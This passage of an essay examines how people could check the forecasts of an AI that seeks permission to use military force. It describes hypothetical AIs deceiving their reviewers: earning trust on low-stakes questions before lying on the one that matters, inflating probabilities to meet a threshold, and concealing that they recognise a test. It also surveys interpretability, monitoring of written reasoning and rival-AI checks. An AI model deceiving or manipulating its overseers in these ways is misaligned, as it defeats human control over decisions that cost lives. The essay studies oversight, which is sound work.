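All the tests of past forecasts measure ability. A forecaster that passes them because it knows a great deal can later say something it doesn't believe.

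Suppose an AI has made 999 honest forecasts with an average Brier score of 0.10. It privately thinks there is a 0.2 chance of a massacre, but it says 0.95 because it wants permission to intervene. Even if somebody could later score this forecast, we should expect the lie to raise the AI's average by less than 0.001, and nobody can score it if the AI intervenes. Comparing the AI with an ignorant rival wouldn't expose the lie either, because the comparison would only show, correctly, that the AI knows more.

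An intervener that lies on purpose will choose when to lie, so a thousand honest answers are weaker evidence about the next one than they would be if lies came at random. It will earn trust by telling the truth for years about elections, harvests and small wars, where it loses nothing by being honest, and then lie about the war that matters to it.

An AI could exaggerate its forecast without malice. Suppose it counts each death an intervention causes as equal to five deaths prevented, so that in the running example it needs a chance of success above 0.5. States count each death caused as seven and require 0.7. If the AI's real estimate is 0.6, it believes that many people will die for no good reason if states refuse permission. It could meet their threshold by reporting 0.75. States in the same position have often exaggerated, and we would only know that an AI was different if we knew something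 about its character as well as its forecasts.

Reviewers could test whether an AI adjusts its forecasts to get permission to use force by giving it the same evidence twice, once when permission depends on its answer and once when nothing does. A forecast of 0.75 in the first case and 0.6 in the second would show that it does. But the test works only if the AI can't tell that it is a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases from Anthropic's checks of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. An intervener watching a real army through live satellite images could tell a real crisis from an exercise even more easily.

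### Looking inside the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made that discovery by examining the model's internal activity, which suggests a more direct way to check honesty. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works. Their method trains one copy of the model to describe an activation in ordinary words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The reconstruction will fail unless the description carries information about the activation. However, the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their main findings by other means.

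Ideally, a judge could read off the probability that an intervener actually believes and compare it with the one it states. Nobody can do this reliably yet. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining how neural networks work and now concentrates on research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is among the more promising methods, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, but Lindsey writes that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

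An easier method is to read the reasoning that many AI systems write out before they answer, but this method is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A system that far outperformed people at forecasting wars would probably leave even more of its reasoning unwritten.

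Outside inspectors may eventually have better tools. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan at Transluce, a research organisation, to train an AI that answers questions about other AIs, such as whether a model has an objective it would not disclose when asked. This is still only a plan, and people relying on such an assistant would need grounds for trusting it too.

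Even perfect inspection would establish only that the intervener believes its own forecast, as Johnson and Tierney's leaders on the eve of war also do. Reviewers therefore need evidence of ability from the record and evidence of honesty from another source, because the forecast is worthless if the intervener lacks either. If they are 90 percent sure that the AI is able and 70 percent sure that it is honest, and the two doubts are unrelated, they should be only 63 percent sure that its forecast is trustworthy, which is still less than the two thirds they needed in the Benghazi example.

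### Who could do the checking

A rival AI is the only checker likely to follow the intervener's evidence in full. The value of its agreement depends on how independent it is. Suppose reviewers begin with a 0.3 chance that a regime is planning a massacre, and that each AI correctly recognises 80 percent of real plans and wrongly reports a plan in 20 percent of the other cases. One report of a plan raises the chance to 0.63. Two independent reports raise it to 0.87, which is enough for a threshold of 0.7 if the intervention is certain to work. But if the rival learned from the same data and always makes the same mistakes, the chance stays at 0.63 when it agrees. Reviewers could estimate the overlap from how often both AIs were wrong on the same past questions. They would also need to know that the rival has nothing to gain from the war, because a debate between two AIs that both want permission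 to intervene would not test the case for intervention.

Forecasting institutes are better placed to measure the AI's forecasting ability. They can choose questions it hasn't seen, keep them secret until it answers, score every answer and publish both failures and successes. They can also test causal forecasts in simulated worlds, where the true effects are known. An institute that did this for years could tell a government which kinds of forecast to trust and how far ahead to trust them. It would have no special way to check a secret claim about one regime's orders. It would also lose much of its value if the companies whose systems it ranks funded it.

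Governments have spies, satellites and diplomats. They could verify whether a battalion had moved or an intercepted order was genuine, and they could require a developer to let inspectors examine its model. They also have the authority to refuse. But the officials in Friedman's survey were worse at judging probabilities than people who volunteer for forecasting contests, and governments have allies, enemies and voters to consider. A government might reject a sound forecast because acting on it would be expensive, or accept a bad one because it already wanted the war. Several governments with different interests would be harder to mislead, but they would take longer to decide.

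The people who live where the bombs would fall usually have the least say. They can't check a forecast of 0.85 any better than anyone else can, but they may know things that satellites don't show, such as whether the soldiers around the city have relatives inside it. The debate experiments also suggest that ordinary people can judge unfamiliar claims better after hearing both sides. Forecasts don't settle whether cutting each inhabitant's risk of death from 10 percent to 5 is worth leaving the country divided for ten years. On questions like that, the inhabitants' answer matters more than anyone else's, because they would have to live with the result.

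Asking the population is difficult. A regime preparing a massacre won't allow a vote, and a public consultation would warn it of the attack. Some of the population may support the regime, and those who live beside its bases would be in more danger than the rest. Refugees and exiles are easier to reach, but they may accept more harm to remove the regime than the people still in the city would.
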